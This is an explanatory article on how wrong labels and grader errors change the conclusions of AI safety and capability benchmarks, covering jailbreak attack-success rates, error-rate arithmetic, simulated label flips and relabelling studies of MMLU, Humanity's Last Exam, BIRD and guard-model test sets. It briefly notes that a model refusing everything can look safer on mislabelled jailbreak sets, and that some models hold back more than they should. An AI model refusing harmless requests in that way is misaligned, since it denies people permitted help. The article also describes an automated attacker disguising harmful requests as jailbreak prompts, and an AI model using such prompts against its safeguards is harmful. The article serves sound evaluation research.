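# How Annotation Errors Affect the Conclusions of AI Safety Evaluations

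## Labels in safety evaluations and how wrong ones change a result

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does things it should not do, such as explaining how to commit fraud or cheating on a task. Most of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that researchers run on many systems to compare their scores. Each score is a percentage calculated from labels, which record a person's or program's decisions about whether a prompt asks for something harmful, or whether an answer provides it or refuses.

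*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Errors at that rate can leave a published result unchanged or reverse it, depending on which labels are wrong.

An item is one unit of a benchmark, which may be a prompt, a question, a task, or a prompt together with its answer. An item label is the benchmark's fixed answer for an item, such as "harmful", and is the same for every model tested. A response label is the verdict on what one model did on one item. A grader assigns response labels and may be a person, a classifier, a suite of software tests or a language model (a "judge"). An annotation error is a label that differs from the one careful annotators would assign under the benchmark's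 own stated definition.

### From a prompt to a published claim

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with all of these labels. The larger part of the benchmark tests whether language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The prompts cover harms specific to ten countries, such as fraud with the lump-sum deposits that tenants in South Korea pay to landlords.

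For each of 50 kinds of harm per country, a language model wrote 16 candidate requests, a second model scored them, and two native speakers reviewed the best four. They answered several yes-or-no questions, including whether a model that complied would produce harmful content. They were told to answer no for vague or educational requests and for requests about protecting oneself. A single no from either annotator removed the request. Three requests per kind of harm remained, and an automated attacker rewrote each into three disguised prompts, making 450 items per country and 4,500 in all. Each request's "harmful" label carries over to its three items, so one wrong label makes all three wrong. The annotators agreed on 92.7% to 98.1% of answers, depending on the question. These rates are less reassuring than they look because both annotators said yes to more than 90% of the items, and two careless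 annotators who said yes to nearly everything would also agree nearly always.

The benchmark's construction also relied on a grader. The attacker kept a disguised prompt only if another language model, GPT-4.1, judged that it had worked against a trial model. If GPT-4.1 mistook a failed attack for a success, that attack entered the benchmark.

Ten leading models answered all 4,500 prompts, and 27 models built for particular countries answered the 450 prompts for their own country. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on four yes-or-no criteria, which combine into five response labels. Three of the labels count as a successful attack. The mildest of the three, "soft unsafe", covers answers that give partial or indirect guidance without direct harm. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that GPT-5.2 labels successful.

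Human labels also serve as a check on the grader, GPT-5.2. One native speaker in each of seven countries labelled 100 answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.2's labels matched theirs on 82.9% of the 700 answers and differed on about 120.

Among the leading models, the published attack success rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral-Large-3. Several national models had low rates partly because some of their replies were irrelevant or incoherent, not refusals. An error in an item label affects every model's score, while an error in a response label affects only one model's. Errors in the 700 check labels affect how far readers should trust the grader, but they don't change any scores.

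### Kinds of error, and two things that are not errors

Random error doesn't consistently favor one verdict over another. The clearest example is a grader that gives different verdicts when run twice on the same answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language-model graders running with randomness in their output reversed a verdict 13.6% of the time on average, so about 13 or 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark would differ from one run to the next. Much of this instability came from 28% of the questions. Grading each answer several times and pooling the verdicts reduces random error but not the other kinds.

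When labeling errors all go in the same direction, they bias the measured rate in that direction. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had published for jailbreak tests, and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a question is counted as successfully attacked, so this type of error can raise the attack success rate but never lower it. Even with no jailbreak applied, the reported rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including the one with the dating app prompt. These errors can also change how models rank, because a model that refuses everything looks safer on these prompts than one that gives sensible answers to harmless questions.

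Labelling error is differential when the rate of false positives or false negatives differs between the models or methods being compared. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right on 80% of the answers from each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader's errors are mostly false negatives on the first system and mostly false positives on the second. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion noted a similar problem in practice in 2024. Both of their graders often mistook one safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

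An ambiguous item is different from a mislabeled one. The same 160 prompts include ten on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, two clear non-violations and seven borderline cases. The two non-violations are annotation errors, but the borderline cases have no single defensible label, so an auditor who counts them as wrong inflates the error rate. Northcutt and colleagues computed corrected scores without the items on which their reviewers could not settle on one answer.

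Disagreement about what counts as a successful attack is not a labelling error either, but it changes the published rate. Choi and colleagues count a "soft unsafe" answer as a success. Another team might count only answers that disclose directly harmful information, and would publish lower rates for the same answers. Changing the grader can also have a large effect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scored their attack with a set of rules, it succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With a language model as grader, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. Without a written definition of success, nobody can tell how much of that reversal comes from grading errors and how much from different definitions.

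### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and the observed rate

Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader's errors. A case is positive if the behaviour being measured is present and negative if it is absent. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the grader labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity.

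*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a small check of a classifier that identifies similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8% specificity). Its precision on these pairs, the share of positive verdicts that were correct, was 61 out of 64, or 95%.

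The rate that a grader reports mixes true and false positives:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When some labels are wrong, the measured rate equals the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false positive rate times one minus the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the classical relationship for misclassified data, and Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to attack success. Both systems in their example have a true attack success rate of 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, the first has a measured rate of 0.46 (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, the second has a measured rate of 0.60 (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5).

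Now take the classifier of review comments and let the true rate vary while its two error rates stay fixed:

| True rate | Observed rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 87% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 96% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 99% |

At a true rate of 2%, the observed rate is more than double the true rate and most positive verdicts are false, although the classifier is no worse than before. This happens because negatives are so common that the 3% wrongly marked positive outnumber the real positives. The effect matters for safety work, where the behaviour in question is often rare, and it means precision measured on one set of answers does not transfer to another. False positives and false negatives cancel out near a true rate of 20%, and at high true rates the observed rate is too low.

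False positives and false negatives can cancel out in an overall rate, which makes a mediocre grader look good. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader that checked recommended products against a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points, but anyone who relied on individual verdicts was still exposed to all 24 errors.

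The equation also shows when a ranking is safe. If sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for every model, then the gap between any two observed rates is the true gap times sensitivity minus false positive rate, about 0.84 for the classifier above. The gaps shrink and the order stays. Differential error takes that protection away. (Solving the equation for the true rate yields a correction for known grader errors, which is only as good as the estimates of the two error rates.)

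### Counting reversals

Rates are an awkward way to compare two models, because most items do not affect the comparison. Suppose two classifiers sort 1,000 prompts into harmful and harmless, and they give the same answer on 880. Of the other 120, classifier A is right on 70 and classifier B on 50, so A leads by 20 items, or 2 percentage points.

Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 120 items in a 1,000-item benchmark with binary labels. A matches the label on 70 of them and B on the other 50, so A leads by 20. Correcting a wrong label on an item where the classifiers agree raises or lowers both scores by one and leaves the lead unchanged. Where they disagree, the correction takes a point from one classifier and gives it to the other, which changes the lead by 2. If ten of the 70 labels that favor A are wrong, correcting them produces a tie at 60 each. If eleven are wrong, B leads 61 to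 59. Eleven labels are 1.1% of the benchmark, well below the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in typical test sets.

When there are two possible labels, the number of relabelled items needed to reverse a ranking is generally half the lead plus one. More items are needed if auditors delete bad items instead of relabelling them, as they would delete a harmless question from a jailbreak test. Each deletion removes one point from A and adds none to B, so reversing a 20-point lead takes 21 deletions. Rankings from a fitted statistical model have no simple tally, so finding the smallest set of items that would reverse them requires a search.

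The figure of eleven assumes the worst case, in which all the errors are among A's 70 items. If eleven errors were scattered at random across the benchmark, on average fewer than one would fall among A's 70 items and about 0.5 among B's 50, so they would almost certainly not change the result.

Suppose instead that many more labels are wrong, 10% of all 1,000, at random. On average, correcting them moves 7 of A's 70 points to B and 5 of B's 50 to A, so the expected corrected lead is 20 − 14 + 10 = 16. Each of the 120 disputed items has a 0.1 probability of changing sides, which would move the lead by 2, so the standard deviation is 2 × √(120 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.6. A loses its lead only if the result is almost two and a half standard deviations below the expected 16. The chance of that is about 1%, and roughly half of those cases are ties.

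Wrong labels on 1.1% of the benchmark's items could reverse the result, but wrong labels on 10% very probably would not. How many errors could reverse a result is a separate question from how likely the actual errors are to do so, and authors who answer one often write as if they had answered both. The first can be answered from the scores alone, while the second requires knowing how the errors arose.

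The lead drops from 20 to 16 because randomly swapping labels at a rate ε multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2ε. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, random errors shrink a lead on average and do not reverse it. The calculation above starts from the published labels and assumes that errors are equally common among A's 70 and B's 50. If the published labels are instead treated as correct labels corrupted by random mistakes, the observed lead of 20 has already shrunk, and the best estimate of the true lead is 20 / 0.8 = 25. The two answers differ because, when A is the better classifier, it loses a point to a random mistake more often than it gains one. Flipping published labels adds more noise to labels that already contain some, so it is a cautious test as long as the errors are random.

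Label errors are often systematic. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their test sets were. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), the most common source of errors was a benchmark construction rule that did not serve its purpose, for example one that marked an answer as better because it met a formal requirement. Systematic errors can favour either side of the 120 disputed items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes an image recognition benchmark on which about half of the best model's 103 apparent mistakes were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. If A is like that model, the wrong labels are among the items it seemed to lose, and correcting them increases its lead. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the mislabelled images they could correct, where larger models matched the wrong labels more often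 than smaller ones did. If A has learned the annotators' mistakes, the errors are among its 70 items, and it would not take many to reverse the result, since eleven are enough.

### The random-flip test

Most published results are more complicated than a tally of 70 against 50, and a formula for the chance of a reversal is seldom at hand. Simulation takes its place. The procedure is short:

1. Pick an error rate, preferably from an audit of a sample, and a pessimistic one to go with it.
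2. Flip each label with that probability.
3. Rescore every model and repeat the published analysis, whether that is a ranking or a correlation.
4. Do this several hundred or several thousand times.
5. Report how often the conclusion changed.

The second step requires choosing whether to flip a label for all models at once or for each model separately. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can handle the running time and memory use of code, does both. It flips item labels for all models at once because the models share them, but flips verdicts on model-written programs independently because each verdict affects only the model that wrote the program. The flip rate is 3% for verdicts, which is how often they failed to reproduce, and 15% for item labels, close to the 16% error rate found in a comparison with human labels.

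The choice makes a large difference in the example of the two classifiers. If they are replaced with two chat models that are also 20 points apart, and an independent grader gets 10% of its 2,000 verdicts wrong, the expected lead after flipping is still 16. But errors now count on all 1,000 items, including those where the models agreed, so the standard deviation doubles to 13.4. The chance that the leader loses its lead rises from about 1% to about 12%. A test that flips shared labels when the real errors are in the verdicts on individual responses will make a ranking look much more reliable than it is.

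Flips can also follow the pattern of annotators' real mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures how readily language models act, and one of its central findings is that most models hold back more than they should. Its robustness check altered the annotators' ratings 300 times per condition, in the way their disagreements suggested. The rankings stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.98, and the noise made every model appear more ready to act. Annotation error therefore could not have created the finding and, if anything, had hidden part of it. This is a stronger result than a low count of reversals because it shows the direction of the bias.

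Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they flipped labels at rates based on the observed disagreement between GPT-5.2 and the human annotators, and at higher rates. The resulting model rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original rankings. Among the national models, the correlation between the attack success rate and the rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies barely changed, from −0.810 to a mean of −0.806. They add that this does "not rule out systematic bias".

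Their own figures suggest that the caveat matters. By the observed-rate equation, a grader that does better than chance cannot report a rate below its false positive rate or above its sensitivity. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's 2.8% therefore means that the grader's false positive rate on that model's answers was at most 2.8%, and Mistral-Large-3's 98.8% means that the grader missed at most 1.2% of the successes there. If those limits held for every model, the grader, GPT-5.2, would have disagreed with the annotators on about 3 answers in 100, but it disagreed on 17. Its error rates, measured against these annotators, must therefore have varied a good deal from model to model. This need not have changed the models' order, and it plainly did not change the extremes, where the gap is as wide as 2.8% against 98.8%. It could, however, have changed the order of GPT-5.4 at 47.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 43.4%.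 Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model, which a pooled agreement of 82.9% does not show.

### Why a confidence interval does not cover wrong labels

Many evaluations report a 95% confidence interval beside each score. An ordinary interval shows how much the score would vary if the researchers had drawn a different sample of items and labelled them in the same way. It does not account for bias in the labelling, which shifts the score and the interval together.

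For the two classifiers, the interval around A's lead of 2 percentage points runs from about −0.1 to 4.1. If the benchmark were ten times larger with the same proportions, A alone would be right on 700 items and B alone on 500. The interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 2.7 points, and the lead would look secure. Random label errors at a rate of 10% would no longer threaten it either, because they average out. But 101 wrong labels among A's 700 items would still reverse the order, and that is 1.0% of the benchmark, about the same share as before. Adding items therefore protects the result against chance but not against a systematic fault in the labels.

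*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) breaks down the variance of a score and finds that adding more items does not reduce the part caused by disagreement between graders. Some published confidence intervals leave out more than this disagreement, because they reflect only the variation across repeated runs on the same items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, and cites OpenAI's own warning that its resampling of attempts can make intervals too narrow.

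An interval can be widened to include uncertainty about the classifier's average error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling the 82 papers in its study 10,000 times and drawing new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, because these were estimated from only 70 and 94 checked pairs. The resulting interval still assumes that the error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs the classifier labelled, so it leaves out differential error.

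## General benchmarks that were relabelled, and whether the order of models changed

Simulated errors show how wrong labels could affect a result. Measuring their actual effect requires finding the wrong labels, correcting them and scoring the models again. Researchers have done this for several general benchmarks, which test ability rather than safety. The order of models changed a great deal on some of these benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

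In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the rankings of models on the full test sets, despite the word "Destabilize" in their paper's title. The rankings changed only when they calculated what would happen on data with more errors of the same kind.

### Confident learning and the human check

Their ten datasets were too large to recheck by hand (one holds 50 million drawings), so they used a method called confident learning to pick out the likeliest errors, and paid people to check those. The method needs no clean labels to start from. It compares each given label with the predictions of an ordinary classifier:

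1. Obtain the classifier's probability for every class on every item. The classifier must not have trained on the item in question, because it could have memorised a wrong label. The usual solution is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the others.
2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the classifier gives to that class on the items that carry its label. If images labelled "cheetah" get an average cheetah probability of 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. Classes that the classifier finds hard get lower thresholds.
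3. Count given labels against likely true ones. An image labelled "tiger" with a cheetah probability of 0.8 clears the cheetah threshold and adds one to the cell "labelled tiger, probably cheetah". If an item clears several thresholds, it counts only for the class with the highest probability.
4. Rescale each row of this table to the number of items that carry the label. The share of items for which the given and likely labels differ is the estimated error rate.
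5. If the estimate comes to 500 errors, flag the 500 items on which the given label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. A photo of a tiger may be more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but the method treats blurred and sharp photos of tigers as equally likely to be mislabelled that way.

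Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. The workers saw the given label and the classifier's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

| Dataset | Items flagged | Errors confirmed | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
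| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items as errors, and the 3.3% estimate is based on these.

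Some of these are not annotation errors in the strict sense. Of the 2,916 errors counted in ImageNet, workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 images and found neither label right for 293. For the other 1,195, they either found both labels right or reached no majority, so those images are ambiguous. Excluding them lowers ImageNet's error rate from nearly 6% to about 3.4%.

But the method also misses problems. Experts checked a sample of ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. The experts spent more than a minute on each image, while the crowd workers had spent five seconds. This result raises the estimated share of images with problems in the whole set to nearly 20%, although more than half of the problems in the sample were again images that fitted both labels.

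### The noise-prevalence experiment

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 existing image classifiers on the 1,428 ImageNet images with an agreed correction, and the corrected labels almost reversed the ranking. NASNet, one of the largest classifiers, matched 19.6% of the original wrong labels, more than any other, but only 66.3% of the corrected labels, which put it 29th. ResNet-18, a small classifier, matched the fewest wrong labels (6.5%) and the most corrected ones (82.4%).

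Excluding images with no agreed label, these 1,428 images make up only 2.9% of the test set. Correcting their labels changes the difference in accuracy between ResNet-18 and NASNet by 29 percentage points on these images, but by less than 0.9 points on the whole test set. That is too little to matter between two classifiers so different in strength.

How common would such errors have to be before the order changed? To find out, Northcutt and colleagues kept the classifiers and all 1,428 images, with corrected labels, and removed correctly labelled images at random. The noise prevalence N is the share of the remaining images that originally had a wrong label. A classifier's expected accuracy is then a weighted average:

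accuracy = N × accuracy on the mislabelled images + (1 − N) × accuracy on the rest

ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, a deeper classifier of the same design, once about 9% of the test images are mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues call this an increase of "just 6%", but they mean percentage points, so errors must become three times as common. To reach that level, about 69% of the correctly labelled images have to be removed. The result is therefore relevant only to datasets with a higher share of label errors than ImageNet, and only if those errors are of the same kind.

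That condition is demanding because the 1,428 images are ones where a single classifier confidently disagreed with the label, rather than a random sample of ImageNet's errors. The corrected label is the one that classifier suggested. Not every weaker classifier did better on these images, either. AlexNet, an early classifier, came last of the 34 on the corrected labels. A similar result for CIFAR-10, another image dataset, is based on only 18 corrected images.

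### Relabelled benchmarks for language models

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, widely used by developers to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and called the result MMLU-Redux. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the answer key matched it. More than 9% of the questions failed at some step. The estimate for the whole of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its questions, including one where the option marked correct for preventing future Ebola outbreaks was to send in European and American army teams.

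Gema and colleagues report that model rankings changed, but their evidence comes from the five subjects with the most errors, and they dropped the faulty questions instead of rescoring them with corrected answers. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. Only 43 questions remained in that subject, so each was worth more than two percentage points, and a handful of answers could have moved a model many places even if the deleted questions had been sound.

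Their other example must contain a mistake. They give GPT-4 a score of 91% on all 100 Human Sexuality questions and 43% on the faultless ones. But a score of 91% means GPT-4 got only nine questions wrong. Even if the subject had as many faulty questions as Virology, leaving 43 faultless ones, GPT-4 would have scored at least 79% on those. MMLU-Redux is good evidence about how many questions are faulty, but much weaker evidence about how the faults affected the order of models.

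Developers tend to call an old benchmark saturated when models reach about 95% on it, and to blame the remaining failures on bad labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) tested whether bad labels explain those failures. Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from fifteen such benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. A perfect score should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

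On most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad labels or bad questions explained more than half of the models' failures. The other failures were real, and on most of the benchmarks no model reached 100%. For instance, most models could not work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen, it is the coffee that fills with ink. The developers were right about the labels but should not have concluded that the models had nothing left to learn from these tests.

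Searching this way affects the corrected scores because it finds wrong labels that counted against a model but misses any that all the models matched. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method on four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. Experts reviewed only the items on which the combined answer of a group of language models disagreed with the label. All other labels stayed the same, so the group's own score could rise but never fall. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, and that the models performed up to 15% better on corrected labels.

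### Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can also collect wrong labels as it is built. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 difficult questions from experts, rejecting any that leading models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key passes this screen easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures the effect on ImageNet, where, by a later relabelling, 11.1% of all images are mislabelled, compared with 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

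FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of those systems and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

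The exam's makers responded with their own review, which estimated expert disagreement at about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and at 25% under conditions closer to those of FutureHouse's audit. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for deciding when a question counts as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. Corrected labels do not account for all of this gain, because the team could also rewrite a question when repairing it, for example to supply a missing condition. All eight models scored higher, so their order did not necessarily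 change.

Relabelling the questions also does not correct the grader's mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of several physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists sorted each case as a faulty question or reference answer, a wrong verdict by the grader, or a real mistake by the model. They concluded that models have nearly saturated the leading physics benchmarks, a result the uncorrected scores had hidden.

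### A leaderboard that changed and one that barely did

Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for them, counts a system's query as correct if it returns the same result as the annotators' query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the 498 questions in an official subset. Some arose because the annotators lacked background knowledge. For example, they took "K-12", which includes kindergarten, to mean grades 1 to 12, and they left out racing drivers who finished a lap or more behind the winner.

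Jin and Zhu then drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. On average, systems moved five places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from 7th place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from 2nd to 11th.

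They found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.32 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical orders and values close to 0 mean unrelated ones. The small sample is not the main reason for the low correlation, since before correction the ranking on these 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. But with only 16 systems, the 0.32 is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.7.

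Jin and Zhu corrected more than the labels. They changed the annotators' query in 41 questions, but also reworded 19 questions, revised the background information in 17 and altered the data in 6. The ranking with only the queries corrected had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected ranking. Rewording unclear questions therefore had a considerable effect of its own.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a very different outcome for ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images. Its makers kept only images that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the labels that the benchmark accepts is correct. On a sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, corrections by two AI judges raised the accuracy of the best of 103 classifiers by 10.5 points. The order of the classifiers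 changed little, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the old and new rankings.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 103 classifiers form 5,253 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.90 means that about 5% of those pairs, some 260, changed order. The text-to-SQL study's Spearman correlation of 0.32 usually corresponds to a tau of about 0.2, which would mean that nearly two in five pairs changed order.

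The gain of 10.5 points depends on a lenient scoring rule, which accepts both the corrected answer and the original label, so no classifier's score can fall. On the ImageNet half, where people had relabelled the images, the lenient rule adds 8.0 points to the best classifier's score. A strict rule, which accepts only the classes that people found in the image, adds 1.0 point. Under the strict rule, 26% of the best classifier's former errors become correct, and 13% of its former successes become errors because the labels they matched named things that were not in the image. The classifier had almost twice as many successes as errors, so these changes add about 9 points and remove about 8. Tau under the strict rule is 0.93, and no classifier in the top ten moves by more than two places.

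Correcting labels can change other conclusions even when the ranking of models stays the same. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also measures effective robustness, which is how much better or worse a group of models does on hard images than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. For 22 models trained on images and text, the corrections moved this figure from −3.7 points to +2.1 on the whole benchmark, so models that had seemed fragile now seemed robust. This reversal depends partly on the AI judges' corrections. On the half that people had relabelled, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

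### What decides whether the order changes

Whether relabelling changes the order of models depends as much on the gaps between them as on the number of errors. On BIRD the gaps were tiny. MAC-SQL's relative gain of 29.3% fits a rise from 58 correct answers to 75, which means that it was originally only four questions behind CHESS, although it ranked 14th and CHESS 7th. The verdict changed on an average of 24 of the 100 questions for each system. ImageNet-Hard's 103 classifiers range from ordinary image classifiers to models trained on billions of images, so many pairs are probably too far apart for a few points to change their order. Because such pairs raise tau, a high tau over a hundred models can hide changes among the top few, which interest most readers more.

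The direction of the errors also matters. Correcting BIRD affected the systems' scores differently. CHESS gained 19 points, while OpenSearch-SQL, which had ranked five places above it, lost ground.

This is partly because some systems had received credit for matching the annotators' mistakes. On 12 questions, CHESS went from failing to passing when only the annotators' query was corrected, and on 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had counted repeated entries more than once. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of those five, and it lost both points when the labels were corrected. Its score fell from 56% to 52%. NASNet's results on the mislabelled ImageNet images follow the same pattern.

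Credit for matching wrong labels does not necessarily change the order of models. On ImageNet-Hard, 13% of the best classifier's successes were due to wrong labels, but the order stayed the same when the strict rule stopped counting them. The most likely explanation is that wrong labels had raised the other classifiers' scores to a similar degree.

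## Harmful or harmless: labels in the test sets for guard models

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers use guards to block harmful requests to a chat model, harmful answers from it, or both. Researchers test guards on labelled prompts and answers, so a guard's score measures how often it agrees with the labels. When a guard and a label disagree, either may be wrong. In 2026 several teams, most of which had their own guard to promote, rechecked the labels.

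### How the sets define harm

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind eight test sets. BeaverTails pairs questions with a model's answers, and its labels apply only to the answers. ToxicChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, labelled for toxicity and for jailbreak attempts. WildGuardMix combines synthetic and public material and has separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused. Its test portion is called WildGuardTest.

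The other sets define harm differently. In HarmBench, an answer counts as harmful only if it contains an unambiguous instance of the behaviour the attacker wanted, so general discussion of the subject does not count. In JailJudge, the label depends on whether the answer breaks a written policy that covers 14 kinds of hazard. More than 28 annotators labelled PKU-SafeRLHF with the help of language models, and they could label an answer safe even if the question was harmful. The same answer can therefore be labelled safe in one set and unsafe in another without either label being a mistake.

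### What the F1 score counts

Most papers on guards report an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Suleymanov and colleagues tested WildGuard, a guard released with WildGuardMix, on 1,785 items from the eight sets. It flagged 721 of the 817 harmful items (true positives), missed the other 96 and wrongly flagged 190 harmless items. Its precision was 79%, its sensitivity 88% and its F1 score 0.83. The F1 formula does not include the 778 harmless items that WildGuard correctly let through.

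F1 depends heavily on how many items carry a harmful label. Judging from the scores that Suleymanov and colleagues report for BeaverTails, about 138 of their 150 sampled answers were labelled unsafe. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.96 on that sample, higher than the 0.88 scored by WildGuard, the best of the guard models.

A guard model can also score well while judging the prompt instead of the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tested a guard for answers on matched pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. After ordinary training, the paper's guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the prompt, yet its average F1 on six standard benchmarks was 72.8 out of 100. Further training on such pairs raised the average to 83.6. If annotators sometimes label a harmless answer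 unsafe because the prompt is harmful, a guard that makes the same error is scored as correct.

### Relabelling the prompts that classifiers found hard

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel prompts from the training portion of WildGuardMix, whose original labels they attribute to automated labellers. Confident learning targets labels that a classifier confidently rejects, but Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts on which classifiers were undecided:

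1. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts.
2. They applied the classifiers to the other nine tenths and averaged the three estimates of the probability that each prompt was harmful.
3. They kept prompts with an average between 0.35 and 0.65.

Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The median time per prompt was 57 seconds. Removing nonsensical or unclear prompts left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The team also reduced the four ratings to two.

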